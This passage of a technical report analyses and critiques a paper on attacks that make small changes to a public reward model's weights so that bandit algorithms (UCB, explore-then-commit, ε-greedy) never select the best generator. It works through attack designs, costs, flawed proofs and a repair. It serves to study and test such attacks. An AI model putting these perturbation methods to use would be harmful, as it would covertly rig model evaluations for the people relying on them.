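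The **trajectory-free attack** aims only to prevent the bandit from choosing the best arm. The attacker still assumes a sequence of rival arms, which Hosseini and colleagues take in turn. In each round, the assumed rival has to beat the best arm but not the other rivals, so T−K inequalities are enough. Hosseini and colleagues note that the attacker could shorten δ further by choosing a better sequence, for instance with a heuristic.

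The **online score-aware (OSA) attack** builds its list of inequalities while simulating the run. It starts with δ = 0 and computes every arm's UCB score under the current δ in each round. If the best arm leads, the attack adds an inequality requiring the runner-up to beat it, then solves the programme again with every inequality collected so far. Otherwise, it moves to the next round. The attack is called "online" because of this simulation, but the attacker still delivers a single δ before the real run begins.

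| Design | Number of inequalities | K = 3, T = 100 | K = 5, T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trajectory | (T−K)(K−1) | 194 | 3,980 |
| Trajectory-free | T−K | 97 | 995 |
| OSA | about log T in the experiments | about 5 | about 7 |

The OSA figures in the table assume that the number equals log T, but the paper claims only that the number grows at about that rate.

Hosseini and colleagues estimate that solving a programme with n inequalities takes roughly n³ + dn² operations, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The shortest δ is a combination of the D vectors, as in the four-round example, so a solver can work with the dot products between those vectors, which take about dn² multiplications. It then has to find n coefficients, which takes about n³ operations. With three arms, 100 rounds and 1,000 features, the formula gives about 45 million operations for the full trajectory and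 10 million for the trajectory-free list. Solving five OSA programmes, with one to five inequalities, takes about 55,000.

On synthetic data with UCB, all three designs reached an ASR of 100% with every number of arms and features the researchers tried. OSA was so much faster that they plotted the times on a logarithmic scale. The number of inequalities in OSA grew roughly as log T for horizons from 10 to 100,000 rounds, a range over which log T increases only fivefold while the horizon increases ten-thousandfold.

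They do not prove that so few inequalities suffice, and it is not obvious why so few would. The shortest δ leaves the best arm only just behind the runner-up. Pulling the runner-up lowers its UCB bonus, so one might expect the best arm to retake the lead often and need a new inequality each time.

The time saving may also be smaller than it appears in the plot. In the printed pseudocode, the full-trajectory and trajectory-free attacks solve a new programme in every round as the list grows. Only the last solution matters, because the assumed sequence doesn't depend on δ. If the timed code worked this way, it did about 30 times as much computation as the full-trajectory attack needed with three arms, 100 rounds and 1,000 features. OSA would still need much less computation according to the complexity formula.

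The pseudocode has other problems. Its OSA routine omits the step that replaces the best arm with the runner-up, and its full-trajectory routine uses the mean feature vector of the losing arm where the derivation requires w. Under the paper's assumptions, these two vectors are equal when the losing arm is the best arm, but not when it is another rival. The code used for the experiments may well be correct, but the printed pseudocode would not reproduce them.

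### What the exploration bonus adds

It should be hard to stop UCB from choosing a good arm for long, because an arm's bonus keeps growing while it goes unchosen. The calculation below uses the assumptions of the earlier table, with identity covariance and a gap of 1.

Suppose there are two arms and 1,000 features, and after 1,000 rounds the bandit has pulled the best arm, A, only once. A's bonus is √(2 log 1,000), or 3.72, and B's is 0.12. The difference between the bonuses plus the score gap of 1 gives a threshold of about 4.6. But A's average is a single image, so its sampling noise has not been averaged out, and D is about 31.7 long. The norm needed for this comparison is therefore 4.6/31.7, or about 0.145.

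If the bandit had sampled A more often, the bonus would be a smaller obstacle, but D would be shorter too, and the attack would need a larger change.

| Samples from A after 1,000 rounds | Threshold | Length of D | Norm of the shortest δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.60 | 31.7 | 0.145 |
| 5 | 2.54 | 14.2 | 0.179 |
| 10 | 2.06 | 10.1 | 0.203 |
| 50 | 1.41 | 4.8 | 0.293 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 2.4 | 0.408 |

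These values are averages. The score of A's only image has a standard deviation of 1, so the norm in the top row lies between 0.11 and 0.18 in about two-thirds of cases.

Nearly all of the shift comes from lowering the score of A's one image from 1 to about −3.6, while B's running mean hardly moves. Every earlier comparison on this path uses the same image of A, so the same δ shifts those comparisons by about 4.6 too. The shift needed is smaller there, about 2.5 after 11 rounds and 4.4 after 501, so a δ only slightly longer than 0.145 should keep A from being chosen from round 3 onwards. Longer runs increase the required norm only a little, with a threshold of 5.8 and a norm of 0.183 after 100,000 rounds if A still has one sample.

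A full-trajectory attack with several rivals can't rely on this, because it also has to determine which rival wins each round. When rivals have supplied many images, their average feature vectors lie close together, so the D between them is short.

### Explore-then-commit and ε-greedy

The attacker's task is simpler against explore-then-commit than against UCB. The bandit samples each arm five times whatever δ is, so the counts are known in advance, and there is no exploration bonus. Putting a chosen rival ahead of the best arm when the bandit commits takes one inequality, and making that rival the overall winner takes K−1, one for each other arm.

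For ε-greedy, the inequalities again contain no bonus, but the counts depend on random draws that the attacker may not know.

Hosseini and colleagues report an ASR of 100% for both rules over 100 rounds. With a linear reward model, constructing the attack took less than a second for three or five arms and for 1,000 or 10,000 features. Attacks on a neural network with one hidden layer took longer to construct. The table gives the times in seconds.

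| Bandit rule | Arms | 3,000 hidden units | 6,000 hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 3 | 22 | 12 |
| ε-greedy | 5 | 18 | 13 |
| Explore-then-commit | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Explore-then-commit | 5 | 4 | 9 |

For ε-greedy, the wider network took less time to attack than the narrower one. The paper does not explain why. It also does not report how many runs each entry is based on, so small differences between the times mean little.

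These results narrow down what ASR could mean. Explore-then-commit samples the best arm five times before it commits, and no change to the weights can prevent that. If ASR counts rounds, an ASR of 100% must exclude the exploration phase.

The random picks of ε-greedy raise the same difficulty. Even if ε were at its minimum of 0.01 throughout, a bandit with three arms would have only about a 72% chance of never picking the best arm at random in 100 rounds. A perfect score probably means that those picks weren't counted or that the attacker knew the draws. Liu and Shroff allow for random picks in their definition of success. Their attack makes ε-greedy pick the target with probability at least 1 − ε(K−1)/K, which is 99.3% with three arms and ε = 0.01.

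### Whether the bandit follows the assumed path

For UCB, any solution to the full-trajectory list of inequalities guarantees that the bandit follows the whole plan. If the bandit has followed the plan up to some round, the counts match those the attacker assumed, so the inequalities for that round are correct. They ensure that the planned arm has the highest score, so the bandit picks it, and the same reasoning applies to the next round.

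With three or more arms, this reasoning fails for the trajectory-free list because the list does not determine which rival wins. Suppose that under the altered weights A's first image scores 0, B's first two score 0.20 and 0.88, and C's first three score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6. The attacker plans for seven rounds and assumes the order B, C, B, C after each arm has been chosen once. All four inequalities hold. The table gives the UCB scores in the resulting run.

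| Rounds completed | A | B | C | Planned arm | UCB picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.482 | 1.682 | 1.982 | B | C |
| 4 | 1.665 | 1.865 | 1.777 | C | B |
| 5 | 1.794 | 1.809 | 1.869 | B | C |
| 6 | 1.893 | 1.879 | 1.693 | C | A |

The inequality for the last round compares A with the average of two images from C. On the planned path, C would have won with a score of 1.939. But three images have come from C by then, so its bonus is smaller, and UCB picks the arm the attack was meant to exclude.

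The damage is limited when the attacker takes the rivals in turn. Until UCB returns to A, some rival has always supplied at least as many images as planned. The inequality for that number of images belongs to the same round or a later one, where the threshold is at least as high, so this rival beats A. The argument fails only once some rival has supplied more images than the list covers. With three arms and 100 rounds, that can't happen in the first half of the run, and with two arms it can't happen at all, because there is only one rival.

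OSA has a different weakness, which can appear with just two arms. It changes δ as it goes, and a later δ may change the choice in a round that was already correct under an earlier one. Suppose the weights are (1, 0), A's first image has features (0.5, 0), and B's first two images have features (0.6, 1) and (0.6, −3). In round 3, B leads by 0.6 to 0.5, as wanted, so OSA adds no inequality. In round 4, A's larger bonus puts it ahead, and OSA computes the shortest δ that puts B ahead instead, (0.033, −0.331).

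If we replay the run from the start with that δ, B's first image scores 0.29 and A's scores 0.52, so UCB picks A in round 3. OSA's δ had a norm of only 0.33 partly because OSA left out the round 3 inequality. Including it would have prevented UCB from picking A, but the shortest δ would then have had a norm of 1.19.

Reversals like this should be rarer in high dimension. In the two-feature example, the D vectors of the two rounds point in nearly opposite directions. With 1,000 noisy features, the D vectors for the same pair of arms share A's image and many of B's images, so they point in similar directions. A δ that helps B in a late round then usually helps it in earlier rounds too, as in the calculation with 1,000 rounds. This makes the high success rates plausible, but it does not guarantee that any particular run will succeed.

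Hosseini and colleagues measure OSA's performance but leave a full theoretical analysis to others. Their pseudocode returns δ after the last round without replaying the run. If they had measured ASR while constructing δ, a result of 100% would have been almost automatic, because OSA intervenes whenever the bandit is about to choose the best arm. However, in their test of a defence they measure ASR after shuffling the logged data, which suggests that they did run the bandit again with finished perturbations. They also compared the length of OSA's δ with that of an optimal one, but this does not test whether the bandit follows the same path.

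*Beyond Reward Suppression* proves a guarantee for a whole run, but for a different attack, in which the attacker adds fake records to UCB's starting history and cannot intervene afterwards. The proof uses a fixed level that the target arm's running mean stays above in every later round, while every other arm's UCB score stays below that level plus the target's bonus. For long enough runs, UCB then picks the target in every round, with a probability that the attacker can set arbitrarily close to 1. The other arms never gain new samples, so the counts used in the inequalities stay correct. OSA has no comparable argument, because the winning rival can change from round to round.

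For a given log and a deterministic rule such as UCB, one replay with the final δ shows whether the attack works. If the rule picks the best arm again, the attacker can add an inequality for that round and solve the problem again. The paper doesn't prove that a few repetitions would be enough, or that δ would stay small.

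## What the theorems prove about feasibility, size and delay

Hosseini and colleagues prove two theorems about the full-trajectory attack, in which the attacker dictates every choice after the first K rounds. Theorem 3.3 gives a number of features that guarantees a suitable δ exists, and Theorem 3.4 gives an upper bound on the length of the shortest one. With three or more arms, both proofs rely on a false claim about linear independence. A different argument proves Theorem 3.3 for continuous data and shows that, for normally distributed data, δ still shrinks as 1/√d when the numbers of arms and rounds stay fixed. The bound in Theorem 3.4 is far too loose to explain why δ is small in models of ordinary size.

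### The two statements

Under Theorem 3.3, if the attacker fixes a plan of one arm for each round without looking at the samples, then with probability 1 some δ makes UCB follow the plan. The theorem requires d to be larger than (T−K)(K−1), the number of inequalities in the full-trajectory list. With three arms and 100 rounds, 195 features are enough. The samples must also be independent, and each arm's covariance must have full rank, which means that the arm's samples vary at least a little in every direction.

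Theorem 3.4 assumes that d is at least KT and that the features of a sample are independent of one another. Its other assumptions, which also apply to the earlier table for a single comparison, are that the weights and arm means have length 1, the score gap is 1 and every feature has variance 1.

The shortest δ then has a norm of at most the order of

√(T³ log T · log d / (K d)),

with a probability that approaches 1 as d grows. "Of the order of" hides a constant factor that the paper does not give. For a fixed number of arms and rounds, the limit falls as 1/√d, apart from the slowly growing log d.

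The proof of Theorem 3.4 also assumes, though the theorem doesn't state it, that no arm is pulled in more than a constant multiple of T/K rounds. This excludes an obvious plan, in which one chosen rival arm is pulled in almost every round. For that plan, the same derivation gives a limit K times as large.

### How the proof limits the length of δ

Each inequality has the form δ·D > threshold. Hosseini and colleagues stack the D vectors as the rows of a matrix, called Q here, collect the thresholds in a list R, and look for a δ that meets every threshold exactly, so that Qδ = R. Such a δ misses the strict inequalities only by the tiny margin needed to break ties, so the shortest δ that satisfies the inequalities is essentially no longer than the shortest δ that solves the equations.

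If the rows of Q are linearly independent, meaning that no row is a combination of the others, the equations have a solution whatever the thresholds are. The pseudo-inverse, a generalisation of the matrix inverse, gives the shortest one. Its norm is at most

‖R‖ / σ,

where σ is the smallest singular value of Q. To find σ, add up the rows using coefficients whose squares sum to 1, and choose the coefficients that make the result as short as possible. The length of that result is σ. If two rows nearly coincide, σ is small, and a δ that has to meet two different thresholds on nearly the same D may have to be long. If the rows are linearly dependent, σ is zero and the formula gives no limit at all.

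The numerator, ‖R‖, is easier to bound. The exploration bonus adds at most √(2 log T) to each threshold, and the original scores add a random amount that does not depend on d. Allowing for unlucky draws, each threshold is at most of order √(log T · log d). There are fewer than KT thresholds, so ‖R‖ is at most of order √(KT log T · log d).

Hosseini and colleagues bound σ from below by a product of two factors. One factor, K/T, comes from averaging. When an arm has supplied m images, the next image moves the arm's running mean only about 1/m of the way towards that image, so successive running means lie close together. Near the end of a balanced run, m is about T/K, so 1/m is about K/T.

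The other factor is the smallest singular value of the matrix whose rows are the images themselves, with the arms' means subtracted. It grows as √d because independent random vectors in high dimension have length about √d and are nearly at right angles, so no combination of them is much shorter than √d. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) makes this precise for a matrix with n rows, k columns and independent standard normal entries. When n is large enough compared with k, all the singular values very probably lie within a small percentage of √n. For 99 images, the smallest singular value is about 22 with 1,000 features and 90 with 10,000.

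Dividing the limit on ‖R‖ by K√d/T gives the limit in Theorem 3.4.

This derivation requires extreme feature values to be rare, which independence and a variance of 1 do not guarantee. *The smallest singular value of a random rectangular matrix* (2008) proves a bound of the required kind for independent, identically distributed entries that are sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are at least about as rare as under a normal distribution. Hosseini and colleagues also apply a Chernoff bound to the scores, which also requires extreme values to be rare. Normally distributed features, their own example, meet both requirements.

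The averaging step contains a harmless error. Lemma B.2 uses the smallest eigenvalue, 1/m, of the matrix that turns one arm's m images into running means, but the proof requires the smallest singular value, which can be smaller. For two images, the eigenvalue is 0.5 and the singular value is 0.44. The singular value is still at least 1/(2m−1), so it has the same order of magnitude as 1/m.

### With three or more arms, the rows are dependent

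The more serious problem is that σ is zero in nearly every case with three or more arms. The images are independent random draws, and Hosseini and colleagues argue that this makes the rows of Q independent, but the rows reuse the same running means many times.

Before round T, the bandit has scored T−1 images, and each image creates one new running mean. Every row is the difference between two of these T−1 running means, so at most T−2 rows can be linearly independent. The list has (T−K)(K−1) rows, which is more than T−2 whenever K is at least 3 and T is greater than K+1. With three arms and 100 rounds, at most 98 of the 194 rows are independent, no matter how many features are added.

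An example with three arms and five rounds shows the problem. UCB first tries arms A, B and C once each, and the attacker wants it to pick B in round 4 and C in round 5. Let a₁, b₁ and c₁ be the feature vectors of each arm's first image, and let b₂ be the average of the feature vectors of B's first two images.

| Round | Planned arm | Rows of Q |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | B | b₁ − a₁ and b₁ − c₁ |
| 5 | C | c₁ − a₁ and c₁ − b₂ |

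The row for C against A in round 5 is the difference between the two rows of round 4:

c₁ − a₁ = (b₁ − a₁) − (b₁ − c₁).

An exact solution can exist even when rows are dependent, provided the thresholds are compatible. They are compatible in this five-round example, but not if the attacker adds a sixth round and wants B in it. Meeting the round 4 thresholds exactly requires the first images of A, B and C to have equal scores. In round 5, B's average must then exceed the score of C's first image by 0.488, the difference between the two bonuses. In round 6, the same average must exceed the score of A's first image by 0.525, because the bonuses have grown. No δ can satisfy both requirements, because A's and C's first images have the same score.

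The contradiction arises with any images and any number of features. The equations Qδ = R have no solution, so the δ whose length Hosseini and colleagues set out to bound does not exist.

The attack may still be feasible. The attacker only needs B to win in round 6, by any margin. The equations are stricter than the inequalities, so the inequalities may have a solution even when the equations do not. The proof is therefore incomplete, but the theorem may still be true.

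The argument about the rows does work with two arms. Each round has one comparison, and each comparison after the first involves exactly one new running mean, the one that the latest image created. If we draw each running mean as a point and each comparison as a line, we therefore get a tree. In the example with three arms, the lines between a₁, b₁ and c₁ form a triangle, and such a closed loop makes the rows dependent. A tree has no loops, so with two arms the rows are independent as long as the images are independent.

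The counterexample above and the repair below are original to this report, and nobody has peer-reviewed them. Hosseini and colleagues posted their preprint on 2 February 2026, and its record still listed only that version the next day. A search found no later correction and no review that raises the problem.

### A repair that assigns scores to images

The attacker can work directly with the images instead of the comparisons. If the T−1 images are linearly independent, the attacker can choose any score for each image and find a δ that produces those scores. The attacker can therefore also give each arm's running mean any sequence of values, by choosing the score of the arm's next image to move the mean from one value to the next.

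The remaining step is to choose values for the running means that make UCB follow the plan. Each running mean stays current from when an image creates it until the bandit next pulls that arm. The later that pull is due, the lower the value assigned to the mean, and the value is lowest if the plan never returns to the arm. Consecutive values differ by more than √(2 log T).

In any round, the planned arm is the one due to be pulled now. Every other arm is due later, so its running mean is at least one step lower. The exploration bonus lies between 0 and √(2 log T), so a larger bonus for another arm cannot offset a one-step difference in means. UCB therefore picks the planned arm, the counts stay as planned, and the same reasoning applies to the next round.

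The six-round plan that defeated the equations shows how this works. Here √(2 log 6) is 1.89, so steps of 2 are large enough.

| Running mean | Next pull of that arm | Value assigned | Score needed for the newest image |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, one image | Round 4 | 0 | 0 |
| C, one image | Round 5 | −2 | −2 |
| B, two images | Round 6 | −4 | −8 |
| A, one image | Never | −6 | −6 |
| C, two images | Never | −6 | −10 |

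In round 4, all three bonuses are equal and B has the highest running mean, so UCB picks B. In round 5, the UCB scores are −4.33 for A, −2.82 for B and −0.33 for C, so it picks C. In round 6, they are −4.21, −2.73 and −4.73, so it picks B, as planned.

This argument needs only T−1 linearly independent images, so d must be at least T−1. With three arms and 100 rounds, that is 99 features instead of 195. Theorem 3.3 therefore holds for continuous data, but its condition on d is stricter than necessary.

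For normal data, the linear independence is a standard fact. *More on the Power of Randomized Matrix Computations* (2012) states that a matrix of independent normal entries has full rank with probability 1. It also gives a bound on the smallest singular value that still holds when any fixed matrix is subtracted, so the arms can have different means.

The repaired δ also keeps the 1/√d rate. Its norm is at most the norm of the vector of score changes divided by the smallest singular value of the matrix of images. With T and K fixed, neither the assigned scores nor the spread of the original scores depends on d, so the numerator stays about the same as d grows. For normal features, the denominator grows as √d, and the arms' means can reduce it by at most √(T−1), which is also fixed.

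The repair recovers only part of Theorem 3.4. If a plan pulls one arm for half the run and then leaves it alone until nearly the end, the rule above assigns a single image a score whose absolute value is of order T²√(log T), so the repaired δ grows faster with T than the theorem allows. A better assignment might avoid this, but for three or more arms the theorem's dependence on T and K remains unproved.

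### Full-rank covariance does not exclude repeated images

Theorem 3.3 assumes that the covariance has full rank but not that the data are continuous, which is too weak an assumption for a result that holds with probability 1. Suppose generators A and B both return the same blank image 10% of the time and otherwise produce images with normally distributed features. Both covariances have full rank, but in 1% of runs the first images from A and B are both blank, so every choice of weights gives them the same score. In round 3 of a two-arm run, the bonuses are also equal, so no δ can put either arm ahead. Adding features does not change this 1%.

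Theorem 3.4 rules out this example because it requires independent features. It still allows features that are coin flips, but two images with 1,000 independent fair coin flips coincide with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is negligible. The simplest correction to Theorem 3.3 is to assume that each arm's samples have a probability density, which makes exact repeats impossible.

### The bound in numbers

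If the hidden constant in Theorem 3.4 is 1, the bound on the norm of δ is about 103 with three arms, 100 rounds and 1,000 features. The weight vector that δ alters has length 1, so a δ a hundred times as long would still satisfy the bound. The bound falls below 1 only at about 26 million features, and below 0.1 at about 3.4 billion. The real constant could be smaller than 1, but it would have to be much smaller to make the bound useful at 1,000 features. The last line of the proof also contains a correction factor, omitted from the order-of-magnitude statement, that raises the bound at 1,000 features from about 103 to about 175.

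A direct construction shows how loose this is. Suppose the plan is for UCB to try A, B and C, then alternate between B and C for the rest of the 100 rounds. The attacker can give all 98 images from B and C the same score, apart from a tiny advantage for B that breaks ties, and give A's one image a score slightly more than 2.6 lower. Whichever of B and C has fewer images has the larger bonus, so the two alternate. A's bonus never exceeds the planned arm's by more than 2.6, so UCB never returns to A.

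The table compares the theorem's bound with the norms of two perturbations that carry out this plan. The norms are typical values for normally distributed features under the assumptions of Theorem 3.4.

| Features (d) | Bound in Theorem 3.4, constant 1 | δ from the repair | δ that equalises B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 103 | 57 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 38 | 17 | 0.11 |
| 100,000 | 13 | 5.4 | 0.033 |
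| 1,000,000 | 4.6 | 1.7 | 0.011 |

The values in all three columns shrink by a factor of about 3 for every tenfold increase in d, so the theorem gives the correct rate for this plan. But at 1,000 features, its bound is about 300 times the norm of a δ shown to work, and an even shorter δ may also work.

The repair is much larger than necessary, nearly as much so as the bound, because it separates the running means by steps of 3 when tiny differences would be enough. It proves that a solution exists for every plan, but an attacker would have no reason to use it. The bound is loose because dividing by σ allows for the worst case, in which the thresholds line up with the shortest combination of rows, and the thresholds in this plan do not.

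Even the δ of norm 0.33 does more than an attacker usually wants. Most of its length goes into making the 98 images from B and C score alike, which fixes the order in which the two rivals win. An attacker who only wants to keep A out can leave the images' scores uneven and so use a smaller δ. This agrees with the earlier two-arm calculation, where a δ of norm 0.145 was nearly enough to exclude the best arm for 1,000 rounds.

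The theorems therefore do little to explain the sizes that Hosseini and colleagues measured. Some of their experiments lie outside the theorems' range. Their tests against corruption-resistant bandits include runs with three arms, 1,000 rounds and 1,000 features, yet they report an ASR of 100% where Theorem 3.3 would require 1,995 features and Theorem 3.4 would require 3,000. They also ran the OSA attack for up to 100,000 rounds, where Theorem 3.3 would require almost 200,000 features with three arms. Excluding one arm is a much weaker requirement than dictating every choice, so success outside this range is consistent with the theorems, though they do not predict it.

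### Whether delay grows in proportion to dimension

In their ICLR abstract, Hosseini and colleagues also claim theoretical evidence that an attacker can delay the selection of the best arm in proportion to the dimension. They had already made this claim in an abstract on the NeurIPS 2025 site. The appendix of the ICLR paper proves three theorems, none of which is about delay, so the evidence has to come from Theorems 3.3 and 3.4.

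Theorem 3.3 supports a version of the claim that high dimension makes steering easier. If every plan is feasible up to a certain horizon, so is a plan that avoids the best arm until then. For a fixed number of arms K, the theorem covers horizons up to about d/(K−1), which is proportional to d. The repaired argument extends this to d+1 rounds for any number of arms. But feasibility does not limit the size of δ, and an attacker who may use a δ of any size could simply replace the reward model.

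When δ has to be small, Theorem 3.4 allows only much shorter horizons. For its bound to stay below a fixed value, T can grow only about as fast as the cube root of d, and slightly more slowly because of the logarithms. The table gives the longest horizons for three arms, again with a constant of 1. It limits the norm of δ to 1, which is generous because it lets the change be as long as the weight vector itself.

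| Features (d) | Longest horizon at which Theorem 3.3 makes every plan feasible | Longest horizon at which the bound in Theorem 3.4 is at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 502 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 5,002 | 11 |
| 100,000 | 50,002 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,002 | 38 |

Increasing the number of features a thousandfold multiplies the middle column by about 1,000 and the last column by about 6. Neither theorem shows that a small δ can cause a delay proportional to d.

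The cube root comes from a loose bound, though, so it does not show that such a delay is impossible. For explore-then-commit, the two-arm formula does give proportionality. A single comparison between arms with m samples each takes a δ of norm 1/√(2 + 2d/m) under the assumptions of Theorem 3.4. An attacker who can afford a norm of ε, where ε is below 0.71, can therefore reverse a typical comparison as long as

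m ≤ 2dε² / (1 − 2ε²).

With ε = 0.1, the attack can overcome 20 exploration samples per arm at 1,000 features and 204 at 10,000. This number grows in proportion to the number of features, d. "Delay" describes the result poorly, because a bandit that commits to the wrong arm never returns to the best one.

For UCB, proportionality may be far too modest. In the earlier two-arm run, where the best arm, A, has only one image, the shift needed after t rounds is about 1 + √(2 log t), and D has length about √(d + 2). A δ of norm ε therefore keeps A out until t reaches roughly

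exp((ε√(d + 2) − 1)² / 2).

With ε = 0.2, this is about 1.5 million rounds for 1,000 features and about 50 trillion for 2,000. The delay grows exponentially because A's bonus rises only as the square root of log t, so a slightly larger shift adds many more rounds.

This estimate uses typical values and is very sensitive to the score of A's one image. If that score is one standard deviation above or below its mean, the figure for 1,000 features becomes about 12,000 or 500 million. In practice the logged images would run out first, because the bandit needs a fresh image from B in each of those rounds.

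## Neural reward models that behave almost linearly

So far, every score has been w·x. Many public scorers are neural networks, whose scores are not linear in their weights. But if the change to the weights is small enough, a network's score changes almost linearly with it, and Hosseini and colleagues use this to extend their attack to networks.

### Gradients take the place of features

The gradient of a score lists how fast the score changes as each weight changes. If the image x has score f(x) and gradient G(x), then for a small δ

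new score ≈ f(x) + δ·G(x).

For a linear model, G(x) is x itself and the formula is exact.

For example, a network with one neuron might score an image with one feature, x = 2. The neuron multiplies the feature by a weight u = 0.5 and replaces any negative result with zero. A second weight, v = 0.6, multiplies the result, so the score is 0.6. The gradient is 1.2 for u and 1 for v. The formula predicts that adding 0.1 to both weights raises the score by 0.22, to 0.82. The actual score is 0.6 × 2 × 0.7 = 0.84. The error of 0.02 comes from the product of the two changes. If both changes are half as large, the predicted rise halves and the error falls to a quarter.

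If only v changes, the linear approximation has no error. The same is true of any network that ends in a weighted sum when its earlier layers are frozen. The score is then exactly linear in the final weights, and the outputs of the last hidden layer are the features.

To attack a network, the attacker averages gradients instead of the feature vectors used in the linear attack. D becomes the average gradient of the wanted arm's images minus that of the other arm's images, and the threshold comes from the network's original scores. The quadratic programme is otherwise unchanged, and the shortest δ for one comparison still has norm g/‖D‖.

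δ now has one entry for each altered weight, so the number of altered weights replaces d as the limit on how many independent conditions the attacker can meet. (Hosseini and colleagues use the width of the widest layer as the counterpart of d, which is a more cautious count for a fully connected network.) The 1/√d rate does not carry over so easily. Theorem 3.4 assumes independent features, but all the entries of a gradient depend on the same image. Extra neurons add entries without adding independent information about the image.

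### What the theory of very wide networks adds

The tangent kernel of two images is the dot product of their gradients. In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved that for fully connected networks with random, normally distributed starting weights, the kernel approaches fixed values as all the hidden layers become infinitely wide, and keeps those values throughout training. In *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) point out that the kernel is constant exactly when the model is linear in its weights.

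Width helps because the change is spread over many neurons. Suppose a network has m neurons like the one above, with output weights of +0.6 and −0.6, and divides their sum by √m. To shift the score by 0.22, each weight must change by 0.1/√m. Each neuron's error is proportional to the square of that change, so the total error shrinks as m grows. If instead all the output weights are +0.6 and the network divides the sum by m, each weight must change by 0.1 however many neurons there are.

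| Neurons | Change per weight, sum divided by √m | Largest error | Change per weight, sum divided by m | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

Jacot and colleagues' result uses the first scaling. Liu and colleagues proved that, under this scaling, the network's curvature (how fast the gradient changes) falls roughly as 1/√m within any fixed distance of the starting weights. The gradient's length stays about the same. Their theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks.

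In their theorem, m is the width of the narrowest hidden layer. Hosseini and colleagues say the error is of order 1/W, where W is the width of the widest layer. This cannot be right in general, because Liu and colleagues construct a network with two arbitrarily wide layers and a one-neuron layer between them that never becomes linear. They also trained networks with a narrower layer between two layers of 10,000 neurons. As the middle layer grew from 3 neurons to 1,000, the change in the kernel during training shrank roughly as one over the square root of that layer's width.

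A network with one hidden layer has only one hidden width, so the choice between the widest and narrowest layer doesn't matter. The faster rate is plausible there as well. Liu and colleagues' bound covers the worst δ of a given length. But for the shortest δ for a single comparison, the errors from neurons with positive and negative output weights largely cancel, and a direct calculation for smooth neurons gives an error of order 1/W.

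### Width and the size of δ

The kernel also determines how long δ has to be. With one image a from the first arm and one image b from the second,

‖D‖² = K(a, a) + K(b, b) − 2K(a, b),

where K is the tangent kernel. If K approaches fixed values as the network widens, so does g/‖D‖. Under this scaling, a wider network therefore doesn't reduce the Euclidean norm of δ. Liu and colleagues make the same point about training, where the weights must move at least as far as the required change in output divided by the largest gradient length.

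Practitioners often use a different convention, which starts each weight at a smaller value and drops the factor 1/√m. The required norm then falls as 1/√m, but so does the typical weight. The change relative to the length of the weight vector is the same under both conventions, and with one hidden layer it falls roughly as 1/√m. This relative change would not fall if the network divided its sum by m (right half of the table). Width helps an attacker only under some scalings, much as extra features help only when they add variation that is irrelevant to the score.

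A wide network can, however, avoid the limit that the number of input features places on the horizon. With a linear model and 10 features, at most 10 images can be linearly independent, so the repaired feasibility argument covers only 11 rounds. For a network, that argument requires T−1 linearly independent gradients. Jacot and colleagues proved that the limiting kernel is positive-definite for inputs of length 1, whatever the number of features, if the neurons' response is not a polynomial. Distinct images of length 1 therefore have linearly independent gradients once the network is wide enough. The gradients may still be close to dependent, in which case δ would have to be long and the linear approximation would be less accurate.

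### Trained networks of ordinary size

A public reward model has layers of finite width and trained weights, so these limits need not describe it. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argue that near-linear training results from an often implicit choice of scaling. In their experiments, convolutional networks of the kind common in computer vision performed worse when training was near-linear. They conclude that near-linear training is unlikely to explain the success of neural networks on hard tasks. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) adds that infinite width does not force a network to be linear, and that other infinite-width limits can perform better.

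In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) found excellent agreement between the predictions of networks of practical size and those of their linear approximations. The agreement held across several architectures, training methods and loss functions.

That disagreement is about training, during which the weights move far enough to learn a task. The attack has an easier requirement. It starts from the finished weights and only needs the score to be nearly linear over the distance δ. Any smooth network meets that requirement if δ is short enough, even one that was far from linear during training. For one comparison, the error as a fraction of the required shift is at most about

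½ × curvature × g / ‖D‖².

Liu and colleagues discuss a nearly identical ratio, taken from Chizat and colleagues, with the network's initial training error in place of the gap g. In the one-neuron example, the curvature is 2, the squared length of the gradient is 2.44 and the shift is 0.22. The formula gives 9% of the shift, which matches the error of 0.02. A smaller gap reduces this percentage, so two closely matched generators are easier to analyse with a linear approximation, and they are also easier to reorder.

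The curvature of a trained public model has to be measured or inferred by trying the attack, because theorems about random weights can't establish it.

Whether a network behaves almost linearly also depends on its final step. Liu and colleagues show that if a wide network passes its output through a non-linear function, the curvature no longer vanishes. They tested networks with one hidden layer of 30 to a million neurons. With a linear output, the kernel changed less during training as the width grew, but with a non-linear output it changed substantially at every width. A scorer that squeezes its result into the range from 0 to 1 has a non-linear output. If the function always increases, it preserves which of two images scores higher, but it can change which of two running means is higher.

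### The width experiment

Hosseini and colleagues tested the effect of width on synthetic data, using networks with one hidden layer and a horizon of 100 rounds. With too few neurons, the attack often failed. Above 750 neurons, the attack success rate was 100%. All three attack designs also reached 100% in the tests on non-linear models, and the networks in the explore-then-commit and ε-greedy tests had well over 750 neurons.

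The researchers trained each network on 80% of the logged data and kept 20% for validation. They used ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs, and trained for 100 epochs with the Adam optimiser, a batch size of 1,024 and a learning rate of 0.001. Training minimised squared error, and each sample's target score was its dot product with the best arm's mean.

The target is therefore a linear function of the sample. This makes the task unusually easy, but it doesn't make the trained network linear in its weights, which the attack needs. A network learning human judgements of pictures may move much further from its starting weights. The experiment doesn't show whether 750 neurons would be enough for such a network, or for a longer horizon.

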